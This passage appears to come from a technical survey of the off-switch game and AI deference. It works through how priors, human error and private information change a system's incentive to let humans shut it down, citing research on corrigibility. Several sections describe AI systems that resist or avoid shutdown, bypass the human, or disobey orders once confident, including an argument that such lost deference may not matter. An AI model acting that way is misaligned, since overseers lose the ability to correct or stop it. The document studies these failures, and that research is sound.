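In the first row, the robot is unsure how good the action is but certain that it does no harm, so the human has nothing to prevent. In the third row, harm is less than a third as likely as under the Gaussian belief, but the incentive to defer is twice as strong because the possible harm is much larger. The last row shows the largest incentive possible for this mean and variance. Since $\max(-U,0)=(|U|-U)/2$ and $\mathbb E|U|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$, no belief with a positive mean can give an incentive larger than $(\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}-\mu)/2$.

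Approximating a skewed posterior by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate Δ.

### After eight principals

In the nine-principals example, an irreversible action was worth 1 to a type A principal and −2 to a type B. Before serving anyone, every system would hold back if it could not ask. Asking lets the system act when the principal is type A, which gains 1 half of the time, so Δ is 0.5.

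After eight type A principals, the system with a uniform prior on the share of type A would act if it could not ask. Asking prevents a loss of 2 with probability 0.1, so Δ has fallen to 0.2 before the ninth principal says anything. Δ is still 0.5 for the system that is certain of an even split.

| Second-order prior on the share of type A | Δ for the first principal | Δ for the ninth, after eight A's |
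|---|---|---|
| Certain that the share is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Beta, $k=100$ | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Beta, $k=10$ | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Uniform ($k=1$) | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Beta, $k=0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Certain that all principals share one type, A or B | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The numbers in the last column rise before they fall because Δ is largest when acting and doing nothing look equally good, which here happens when the probability of type A is 2/3. Under the uniform prior, the first type A principal raises Δ from 0.5 to 0.67. Δ then falls with each further type A principal, and after $n$ of them it is $2/(n+2)$.

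If the human is rational and asking doesn't lower the principal's utility, all the systems except the last have a strict incentive to ask the ninth principal. The differences between the systems matter when asking does lower it. If each question lowers the principal's utility by 0.3, the system with the uniform prior stops asking after five type A principals, while the one that is certain of an even split never stops.

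A rare type can matter more than the common ones. Suppose the uniform-prior system moves one percentage point of probability from type A to a type C, for whom the action is worth −50. The expected value of the action falls from 0.7 to 0.19, and Δ rises from 0.2 to 0.7. A mixture of only types A and B cannot represent this possibility, however many principals the system serves.

A Dirichlet process always keeps some probability for new types. If all eight earlier principals valued the action at exactly 1 and α = 1, the ninth has a 1/9 chance of belonging to a new type. If the base distribution $G_0$ for the action's value is Gaussian with mean zero, Δ is 0.04 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.44 for a standard deviation of 10. A modeller who chooses a wider $G_0$ therefore gives the system a stronger reason to ask, even though the system has not yet met anyone whom the action would harm.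 In the earlier example of the indifferent principal, widening $G_0$ instead made new types harder to establish from behaviour.

### Distance from the data

Under a Gaussian process prior, the incentive to defer depends on how far the proposed action is from anything the system has observed. In the earlier example, the prior variance was 1 and the system learned that a five-page report is worth exactly 1 to the principal. Suppose it can now write a report of another length, and that writing no report is worth 0.

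| Proposed report | Δ, length-scale 1 page | Δ, length-scale 3 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 pages | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| 7 pages | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 8 pages | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 11 pages | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With a length-scale of one page, Δ is about 0.10 one page away from the observation and 0.39 three pages away. This is sensible, because the system has the most incentive to ask about unfamiliar cases. But the length-scale determines which cases count as unfamiliar, and a system that wrongly uses a length-scale of three pages has only a quarter as much incentive to ask about an eight-page report.

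When the length-scale is unknown but common to all principals, earlier principals can change Δ without revealing anything about whether people like long reports. In the earlier example, five principals raised the probability of the longer length-scale from 0.5 to 0.95. If a principal is known to value a five-page report at 1, Δ for an eight-page report is 0.25 when that principal is the first and 0.12 when they are the sixth.

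A surprising answer can also weaken deference when the kernel is fixed. With a length-scale of one page, Δ for a six-page report drops from 0.10 to less than 0.0001 if the five-page report turns out to be worth 5 instead of 1. The estimated value is five times as high but the variance is the same, so the estimated probability of harm is close to zero. If the system instead sets the prior variance to 25, the value that best fits this observation, Δ is 0.51.

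### Priors that rule out harm

Some priors, such as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's Dirichlet prior over states, allow only non-negative rewards. That restriction is harmless for predicting behaviour in a task that never ends, but it matters a great deal for deference. If being off is worth zero, no action can be worse than being off, so Δ is zero however uncertain the system is about the rewards. Any loss from waiting, or any chance that the human presses the switch by mistake, then makes Δ negative.

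The remedy is to treat being off as another state whose reward is unknown. Suppose there are two states, the action's outcome and being off, and a uniform prior on how they divide a total reward of 1. The difference between their rewards is then uniform between −1 and 1, and Δ is 0.25. Neither state has a negative reward, but the system now allows that the human might prefer it off.

### Humans who make mistakes

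Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has little idea when to press an off switch, so the car should not offer one. To study the trade-off, they assume a Boltzmann-rational human, who lets the action go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta U}}.$$

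Here β is larger for a more accurate human, as in the earlier examples (the paper uses the reciprocal). For a Gaussian belief they prove that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of π, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done without asking. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first measures how closely the human's decisions follow the value of the action, multiplied by the robot's variance.

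Δ is positive, meaning the robot should wait, if $\beta>2|\mu|/\sigma^2$. Suppose μ is positive, and compare an action worth $u>0$ with one worth $-u$. Under the robot's prior, the good action is $e^{2\mu u/\sigma^2}$ times as likely as the bad one, while the human is $e^{\beta u}$ times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one. When the condition on β holds, the second factor is larger for every such pair, so the expected harm prevented by waiting exceeds the expected benefit lost.

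With mean 1, variance 1 and β = 2, the two factors are equal and the robot is indifferent. Other beliefs with the same mean and variance give different values of Δ. The 5% chance of −3.36 gives Δ = 0.08, because the human hardly ever misses a harm that large. The even split between 0 and 2 gives Δ = −0.02, because there is no harm to prevent and the human can only lower the payoff by mistake. In the nine-principals example, setting β = 2 makes Δ fall from 0.42 to 0.09 instead of from 0.5 to 0.2, and Δ would be negative after sixteen type A principals.

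Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the Gaussian belief and the Boltzmann rule. They describe an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, and reduce the robot's decision to five numbers. These are the probability $p^+$ that the action is good, its average values $e^+$ when good and $e^-$ when bad, and the probabilities $r^+$ and $r^-$ that the human decides correctly in each case. With $p^-=1-p^+$, waiting is worth

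$$p^+r^+e^++p^-(1-r^-)\,e^-.$$

The theorem as printed has $r^-$ in place of $1-r^-$, but the proof has the correct version. Waiting beats acting when

$$p^-r^-|e^-|>p^+(1-r^+)\,e^+,$$

so that the harm the human would stop exceeds the benefit they would block by mistake.

Wängberg and colleagues overreach in presenting their formula as covering any belief and any pattern of error. The formula multiplies the chance of a mistake by the average value of all good or all bad actions, which is correct only if mistakes are no rarer when more is at stake. Boltzmann-rational people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For the Gaussian belief with mean 1, variance 1 and β = 2, the five numbers give Δ = −0.09, but the true value is zero. A designer can correct the error by averaging separately over the harms the human would stop and the benefits they would block.

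Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty can make it more deferential but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who knows from market research how much customers value an action, and whose robot also gets a noisy signal of each customer's preference. The designer could exaggerate the robot's uncertainty by having it treat the signal as noisier than it is. In their calculations, the robot produces the most value when the variance of its belief equals that of the correct posterior. Exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot worse at choosing what to propose, and a human who can only approve or reject a proposal cannot make up for a poor choice. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

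### Information the human lacks

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side know something the other does not. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. It can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

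| Computer's version | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75, because the human can infer from the question that the code is modern. No other pair of policies does as well. A perfectly rational human and an assistant with the same goal therefore do best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the human.

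The prior over the human's private information determines what the assistant does in those cases. If version 2.0 has a probability above 0.75, the assistant's best policy on seeing legacy code is to switch off instead of running the code. The assistant still doesn't ask, because if it asked about both kinds of code, the human couldn't tell them apart.

Garber and colleagues prove that it is optimal for the assistant to always wait for the human when its observations add nothing to what the human knows, and to never wait when the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with software versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If the human can see the full number, the assistant runs one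 kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it sees. In the first example, the human would then make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one more possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. They leave open how often such games arise in practice.

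*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds costs. For example, a warehouse robot can see that a shelf bracket is about to give way, so a fast grasp would be worth −840 to the operator. The operator cannot see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The grasp would be worth 430 if the shelf were sound, so the operator expects it to be worth 49 on average. The robot can act or ask, and asking costs 100.

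If the operator takes a question as a sign of danger, the robot should ask whenever it puts the probability that the operator would want the grasp stopped above 100/840, or about 0.12. In the example that probability is 0.5, so the robot asks. But if the operator keeps to the original 30%, they will let the grasp go ahead even when asked. The robot expects this, so it avoids the penalty for asking and topples the stack. The robot is equally uncertain about the operator's preferences in both cases, so its reason to defer also depends on the operator's prior about what the robot knows.

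In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a strong enough prior led the robot to complete the same shape whatever the human did. An off switch would at least let the human stop the robot. The switch works whatever the robot believes, as long as the robot has left it connected.

### Preferences sent as messages

The original off-switch game takes the robot's belief as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) derive it from data in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The human first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options. The robot starts from a Gaussian process prior, updates on the message, and then replaces the status quo $o$ with a new option $x$, keeps $o$, or defers.

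Let $m$ be the posterior mean of the difference in utility between $x$ and $o$, and $v$ its posterior variance. If the human compares the options with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each, their formula for the value of deferring gives

$$\Delta=\frac{v}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac ms\right)-|m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{v+2\sigma^2}.$$

When σ = 0, this is the Gaussian formula for a rational human. When $v=0$ and there is any noise, Δ cannot be positive. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not use models that output only a single estimate of human utility. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that used only the most probable utility function never deferred. Three ways of approximating the full posterior led to similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

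The kernel affects $v$ directly, because $v=k(x,x)+k(o,o)-2k(x,o)$, where $k$ is now the posterior covariance. Before any data, with a prior variance of 1 and a rational human, Δ for replacing a five-page report with an eight-page one is 0.56 if the length-scale is one page and 0.35 if it is three. Δ is smaller with the longer length-scale because the robot considers the two reports more similar, so it expects less harm from swapping them.

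Comparisons also reveal only the order of the options' utilities. They can establish that $x$ is better than $o$, but how much better depends partly on the prior. The order is enough when asking imposes no burden and the human is rational. Otherwise the robot also has to consider the size of the difference. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if answering is any burden to the human, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They assume that both players know the prior, and leave for future work how the results depend on it and whether designers could choose priors that favour deference.

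Their longer treatment, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examines people with two utility functions who have to choose between options that they cannot rank. It assumes that such a person weighs the two utilities by $w$ and $1-w$, with a slightly different $w$ each time. Let $t$ be the average weight, τ its standard deviation, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the advantages of $x$ over $y$ on the two utilities. The person then chooses $x$ with a probability of about

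$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t d_1+(1-t)d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right).$$

Suppose $t=0.5$ and τ = 0.1. If $x$ is better by 0.1 on both utilities, the person always chooses it. If $x$ is better by 2 on one and worse by 1.8 on the other, the weighted advantage is still 0.1, but the person chooses $x$ only 60% of the time. A robot that assumes a single utility function will interpret this as carelessness. If the robot is also certain of that function, it will not defer, even though the person has made no mistake.

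Letting people answer that two options are incomparable removes this problem. The robot then compares its moves on both utilities, and no other move is better on both than deferring to a rational human. This guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's, because acting at once may also be undominated, and the result gives no reason to prefer deferring.

### Deference without a prior over preferences

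Because Δ is an expected value, a large enough expected benefit or a confident enough belief can always outweigh the reasons to wait. Some researchers have looked for deference that does not depend on the robot's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many states. Its AI has no uncertainty about what the human wants and uses the rewards and penalties for asking to learn when to ask, so how well it defers depends on them.

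Benavoli and colleagues instead propose ranking compliance with a shutdown instruction above everything else. A finite bonus for complying fails once the combined value of the robot's tasks exceeds it. With a *lexicographic* utility, the robot compares its options on compliance first and considers the tasks only to break ties. It learns the value of the tasks from people's choices, but the designer fixes the priority of shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues think this is practical for shutdown because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. The same priority for "do not kill" might prevent the robot from driving at all, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident.

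Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that a robot has non-negative expected value for the human, whatever the robot believes, if its behaviour meets three conditions. It must shut down when told to, and it must ensure that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. Shutting down must also never have negative expected value, since a robot could otherwise make itself indispensable and leave the human no good moment to stop it. Carey and Everitt note that assistance-game robots can fail the first condition when their prior is inaccurate. The three conditions need no prior over preferences, but the second is demanding because the human must know enough about the robot's plans to recognise when to stop it.

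## Proofs and counterexamples in which deference is lost

The incentive to defer, Δ, comes from what the system expects to learn from the human's decision. It vanishes if the system can learn the same thing another way. It also vanishes if the prior leaves out the reward functions that would explain an objection, or makes them so improbable that one objection changes nothing.

### Learning until there is nothing left to ask

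In the nine-principals example, Δ for the ninth principal was 0.2. If the system first watches the ninth principal ask for three short reports, then with β = 2 the probability of type B falls from 0.1 to 0.0003 and Δ falls to 0.0006, so the system has almost nothing left to gain by asking the principal.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, uses this to argue against relying on uncertainty for safety. An AI considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, and gives each a probability of 1/3. They differ so much that no outcome is nearly best for all three. The AI believes that people know which function is right and would achieve fairly high utility under it without the AI's involvement. When the AI starts to act on $U_1$, its programmers move towards the off switch. The AI concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and now gives $U_2$ and $U_3$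 a probability of 1/2 each.

Let $u$ be the outcome the AI can reach that is best for the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$. Let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the outcomes people would reach by themselves if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. The AI prefers shutting down to acting on its current belief if

$$\tfrac12U_2(v_2)+\tfrac12U_3(v_3)\;>\;\tfrac12U_2(u)+\tfrac12U_3(u).$$

Shutting down can be better than compromising even when people are worse than the AI at getting what they want. Suppose the AI could reach an outcome worth 1 if it knew the right function, but its best compromise is worth 0.5 and people would reach 0.7 on their own.

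But the AI can also avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, and then optimise that one. If finding out uses up a tenth of the value, this plan yields 0.9, so the AI resists shutdown. It resists even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn which function is right.

Arbital argues that making the AI believe it can't find out which function is right doesn't restore deference. Shutting down is attractive to the AI only if what people do afterwards depends on the right function, and in that case their behaviour reveals the function. If the AI's uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, people have no advantage over it, so it optimises the average of the remaining functions as it would a fixed goal.

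A milder version appears when the off-switch game lasts more than one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds and a robot with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action. The human can only approve it or switch the robot off, and chooses off. In a single-round game the robot would comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment and then propose the second action. If that action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −2 per round, staying on has an expected value of 49.5. The essay suggests giving the human a third answer, "wait". An instruction to shut down then means that neither action is worth taking, so the robot has no reason to ignore it.

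### Whether the lost deference matters

In the three-function example, people lose control of the AI but get more of what they want, because the AI that resists earns 0.9 by the true utility function and people would have earned 0.7. If the true function is one of the three and the AI is right about how people behave, it is also right that shutdown would be a mistake.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original papers on assistance games, takes roughly this position in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the approach. The exchange appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The AI Russell describes starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously until it does. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior assigned zero probability to every better one. Russell adds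 that an AI whose closest available function gives people 99.9% of the attainable utility would probably still do far better than people could unaided.

The answer to this is that the prior itself is in doubt. Designers want an off switch in case the prior or the model of human choice is wrong, so assuming that both are right removes the reason for having one. If anyone could write down a prior that reliably led to the right answer, the AI could just learn and act. If nobody can, uncertainty over the wrong functions offers no protection once the learning is done. Yudkowsky expects any rule that people can now state to end up with a mean far from human values. The AI also stops asking once more evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain, and it can predict when that will happen.

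Astral Codex Ten illustrates the failure with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about their favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for the colour, hears "red", and carries on with red paperclips. According to the post, the disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a model of human preferences that nothing can correct. The theorems on support and misspecification show that it could, but they do not show how bad the resulting errors would be for any prior a designer might actually use.

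Deference can depend heavily on whether the prior includes a rare type, such as type C, for whom the action in the nine-principals example is worth −50. Suppose type C principals ask for short reports exactly as type A principals do. A system that omits type C ends up with a Δ near zero after watching a few requests. A system that moved one percentage point from type A to type C at the start can never tell the two apart by watching. However many requests it sees, it ends up with a probability of 0.011 for type C and a Δ of 0.56, so it still has a strong reason to ask before acting. Learning therefore need not end deference if only the human's own decision can settle the remaining doubt, provided that someone thought to include type C in the prior.

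*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that the original theorem requires an AI that values learning and is certain it will learn people's actual preferences, and that an AI may not meet either condition. Similarly, a commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human errors do little harm as long as the robot knows exactly how people err, and that the trouble in the fully updated case comes from a wrong model of the human or a wrong prior over values.

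### Orders that no reward function explains

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. The robot assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features. It estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action that is best under that estimate. They prove that the robot can follow an order only if some set of weights in its hypothesis space makes the ordered action best.

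A robot that assumes reward is proportional to a report's length, for example, cannot represent a preference for medium-length reports. If it can write two, five or eight pages, it will never write five, however often the principal orders five.

Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. The same can easily happen with an order to stop. If stopping scores zero on every feature and the robot has two actions with exactly opposite scores, one of those actions is at least as good as stopping under any weights.

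Disobedience is an advantage when the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which acts on the posterior mean of the weights, obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot eventually follows only the orders that are best.

Even with the right hypotheses, the prior can make a robot refuse a reasonable first order. Milli and colleagues prove this without giving a specific case, but the nine-principals example includes one. After eight people had asked for short reports and the ninth principal asked for a long one, the system with the uniform prior still gave type A a probability of 0.51. If it acts on the mean, it delivers a short report, disobeying the ninth principal because of what it learned from the other eight.

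A robot that uses the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the weights that best explain the orders without any prior, doesn't have this problem. If the weights have a generous upper limit, it follows any first order that some weights could justify. A wrong value of β doesn't change its choice of action either, because β only rescales the estimated weights. For a robot with a prior, β also determines how quickly orders outweigh that prior, so an error in β can change what the robot does.

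A single estimate can still be unsafe in other settings. In the off-switch games that Benavoli and colleagues simulated, robots that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Those robots had to decide whether to consult the human, while the robot here has already received an order and only has to interpret it.

Milli and colleagues tested the maximum likelihood robot in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution for each run and new feature values for each action at every step. The simulated human was Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5 in the convention used here.

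- With the right features, the robot earned more than one that always obeyed, and it became less obedient as it learned.
- With some features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and it could earn less than a robot that always obeyed.
- With extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than with the right ones, and it still earned more than a robot that always obeyed.

Geometry explains part of this. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so the robot can't explain eight of the ten orders with any weight. With ten features and randomly drawn values, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights. The more features a robot has, the more orders it can explain, and it has to treat the rest as mistakes. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

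They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had seen. A robot with the right features would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would often have refused, its features are probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test raised the robot's reward when features were missing and did not lower it in the long run when none were.

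### A sign error in the reward model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case where the error is in the robot's code. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9; otherwise, a sign error makes it use $2+52\theta$.

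A robot using the faulty formula values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever θ is and whatever the human recommends.

| Robot's formula | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (90%) | 2 | 1 |
| Sign error (10%) | 2 | −50 |

The bottom right cell has a probability of 5% and contributes −2.5. The best possible total is −1.05, so the human would do better not to use the robot. With these payoffs, the robot is worth using only if the chance of a sign error is below 5.9%.

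An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot is sure that continuing is worth at least 2, so it has no reason to stop. The deference theorems don't apply because they assume the robot has the correct posterior. Carey notes that an erroneous prior could cause the same failure as the sign error.

Now suppose the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path anyway. This strategy earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The rule turns an expected loss into an expected gain without repairing the formula.

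The rule fails if the robot can reach the risky outcome by a path that avoids the switch. The faulty robot then takes that path, and the expected value is negative again. Carey considers giving the robot extra reward for accepting shutdown. If this reward is large, the robot seeks shutdown even when it is working properly, and the human gets nothing. If it equals the reward the robot would have received by continuing from the point where the switch becomes available, the robot leaves the switch in place when avoiding it would slightly reduce its total reward, but avoids it when doing so would bring even a small gain, for instance from using the switch's parts for something else.

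Carey also finds a gap in the ten-order test. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, and perform the bad one whenever it chooses that action. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts these orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

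A broader prior would have prevented the original disaster. Suppose the robot with the sign error had given the correct formula a probability of even 1%, and assumed that people recommend the wrong action one time in 200. When the human recommends the safe action, the probability that the risky one is worth −50 rises to one half. The expected value of the risky action falls to about −11, and the robot follows the recommendation. But this broader prior corrects only the sign error, and the robot that confuses two actions would remain just as dangerous. A designer who had suspected a wrong sign would also have checked the code.

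### A single move against a strong prior

A prior can also defeat deference when it contains the truth and the code has no errors. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a robot whose prior probability $b$ for the less expected shape was below 1/3 completed the L whatever the human did. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give the general form of this *inference ceiling*. Suppose the human's move is one of $k$ equally good moves for the goal they have, and one of $m$ equally good moves for the rival goal. A robot that reads moves literally, as those of a perfectly rational person working alone, raises the probability of the true goal from $b$ to

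$$\frac{mb}{mb+k(1-b)}.$$

The odds grow by a factor of at most $m/k$. In the block game, $k=1$ and $m=2$, so the probability is at most $2b/(1+b)$. If the robot assumed that the human was even more careful, this limit would not change, because it comes from the moves that the two goals share.

A second-order prior can bring a robot to this point quickly. Suppose the robot starts with a beta distribution, with both parameters equal to $k_0$, on the share of people who want the L, and then serves $n$ people who all want the L. The probability that the next person wants the other shape is $k_0/(2k_0+n)$, which is below 1/3 once $n$ exceeds $k_0$. With a uniform prior ($k_0=1$), the third person already has no way of getting the other shape. With $k_0=10$, it takes eleven earlier people to reach that point. A robot certain of an even split never reaches it.

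The ceiling applies to one move. If the same person faces the same choice repeatedly, each move to the side doubles the odds, and a probability that starts at a prior of 0.1 exceeds one half after the fourth move. This repetition doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible.

### Reading moves as signals

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the upper limit with a robot that reasons through several imagined players. The L needs one of the two remaining blocks at the side and one on top, while the other shape needs both at the side. Each correctly placed block scores 1 and each misplaced block scores −1.

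1. An imagined person works alone. When they want the L, they are indifferent between placing a block at the side and placing it on top.
2. An imagined literal robot learns from this person. It usually chooses the better reply but sometimes makes a mistake.
3. A second imagined person chooses moves while anticipating that robot's replies.
4. The real robot interprets the human's move as one made by the second person.

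Suppose $b=0.2$ and the imagined robot's own accuracy, its equivalent of β, is 1. The imagined robot places its block at the side with probability 0.34 after a side move and 0.88 after a move on top. Someone who wants the L expects 1.76 from the top and 1.32 from the side, and is no longer indifferent. Someone who wants the other shape expects −0.24 from the top and 0.68 from the side. Each goal now has its own best move, so if the human is perfectly rational, the robot can infer from one move which shape they want, even with a very lopsided prior.

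People who are less than perfectly rational give weaker evidence of what they want. After a side move, the probability of the other shape is 0.42 if the human's β is 2, so the robot still builds the L. The probability is 0.71 for β = 5 and 0.95 for β = 10. For the literal robot, it can't exceed 0.33.

The method works only if no move is best for more than one goal, so with two moves it can separate at most two goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the resulting strategies are optimal for the whole game if the human also gives up no reward by choosing the informative move. The imagined robot must also make mistakes. If its accuracy rises from 1 to 10, the advantage of placing a block on top for someone who wants the L shrinks from 0.44 to 0.0025, and only an extraordinarily careful person would act on so small a difference.

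The larger risk is that people may not be signalling. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares literal robots with *pedagogic* ones, which assume that the human is teaching. It proves that a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human never does better than a literal robot paired with a human who teaches. The proof shows that the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a human who teaches, that a human who teaches does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does, and that the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human.

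The block game shows the size of the effect. Suppose 20% of people want the other shape, the robot knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational. The table gives the share of people who get the shape they want.

| | Robot reads moves literally | Robot reads moves as signals |
|---|---|---|
| People act as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| People signal | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot builds an L for everybody. The other robot gives all the signallers what they want, but misreads half the people who want an L and place their block without thinking about the robot. It does better overall only if more than half the people signal.

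Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who showed which colours of tile were safe in a grid world. Some earned points only for their own moves, and others also earned points for what a learner did after seeing their demonstration. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot's guesses were at least as accurate as the pedagogic robot's. Milli and Dragan suspect that people differ in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot more. Estimating how much each person teaches made no difference.

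Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that reading moves as signals makes a robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. The table supports this point about control, since anyone who learns the convention can get either shape from the robot that expects signals, while the 20% can get nothing from the literal one. The experiment measured how accurately robots guessed, which matters more when people can't see the robot's mistake and adapt.

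### Broad priors and fixed rules

Broad priors and fixed rules protect against different errors. A broad prior helps when a system's code works but its designers listed too few possibilities. Adding surplus features, assigning 1% to the correct formula and assigning one percentage point to type C each restored obedience or a reason to ask. Broad priors also improve the system's proposals, which an off switch cannot do. But a system with more hypotheses needs more data and computation, and its prior still doesn't cover possibilities that nobody included. Carey doubts that anyone could reason over all possible worlds and values without approximations, and each approximation could introduce another error.

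A fixed rule does not require the designer to foresee the error. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. Removing that incentive is harder than building the override. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of their shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. The robot that avoids its switch and the one that seeks shutdown for the payment are examples of these two failures.

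Two proposals try to remove the incentive to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Nayebi, gives an agent five utility functions, for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. Deference has the highest priority and the task the lowest. Because the task reward is bounded, finite weights can keep it from outweighing the others, and Nayebi proves that the agent defers in the off-switch game even when each side has private information. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Together with other conditions, this makes them ignore the probabilities of running for longer or shorter. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to run longer, though it might still dismantle its switch if the parts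 were useful.

These rules can also be misspecified. Nayebi's agent needs a correct test of whether the switch works, and a robot that confuses shutting down with something else would fail it. People must also notice the danger and press the switch in time. A rule still seems safer than relying on the prior for shutdown, because one command is far easier to specify and check than everything people might want. But the system's willingness to ask still depends on its prior in the many smaller decisions where nobody will use a switch.

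## Simulations with known reward functions: what each prior recovers

The theorems on priors assume exact posteriors and unlimited data. A working system has a few dozen demonstrations and an approximate sampler, and researchers have mostly used simulations to test how well it performs. Nobody can write down a real person's reward function, so nobody can check an inference about it directly. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the reward functions, generates behaviour from them, and compares them with what the learner infers from that behaviour.

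The usual score is the *expected value difference*,

$$V(\pi^*_R;R)-V(\pi^*_{\hat R};R),$$

where $R$ is the true reward function, $\hat R$ is the learned one, $\pi^*_R$ is the best policy for $R$, and $V(\pi;R)$ is the total discounted reward that policy π earns under $R$. It is what the principal loses if the system acts on the learned reward function. Errors that leave the best policy unchanged cost nothing.

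When there are several types, a second score measures how well the learner sorted the trajectories. The *adjusted Rand index* does this by looking at pairs. Let $I$ be the number of pairs of trajectories that share a group in both the true sorting and the learned one. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{I-E}{M-E},$$

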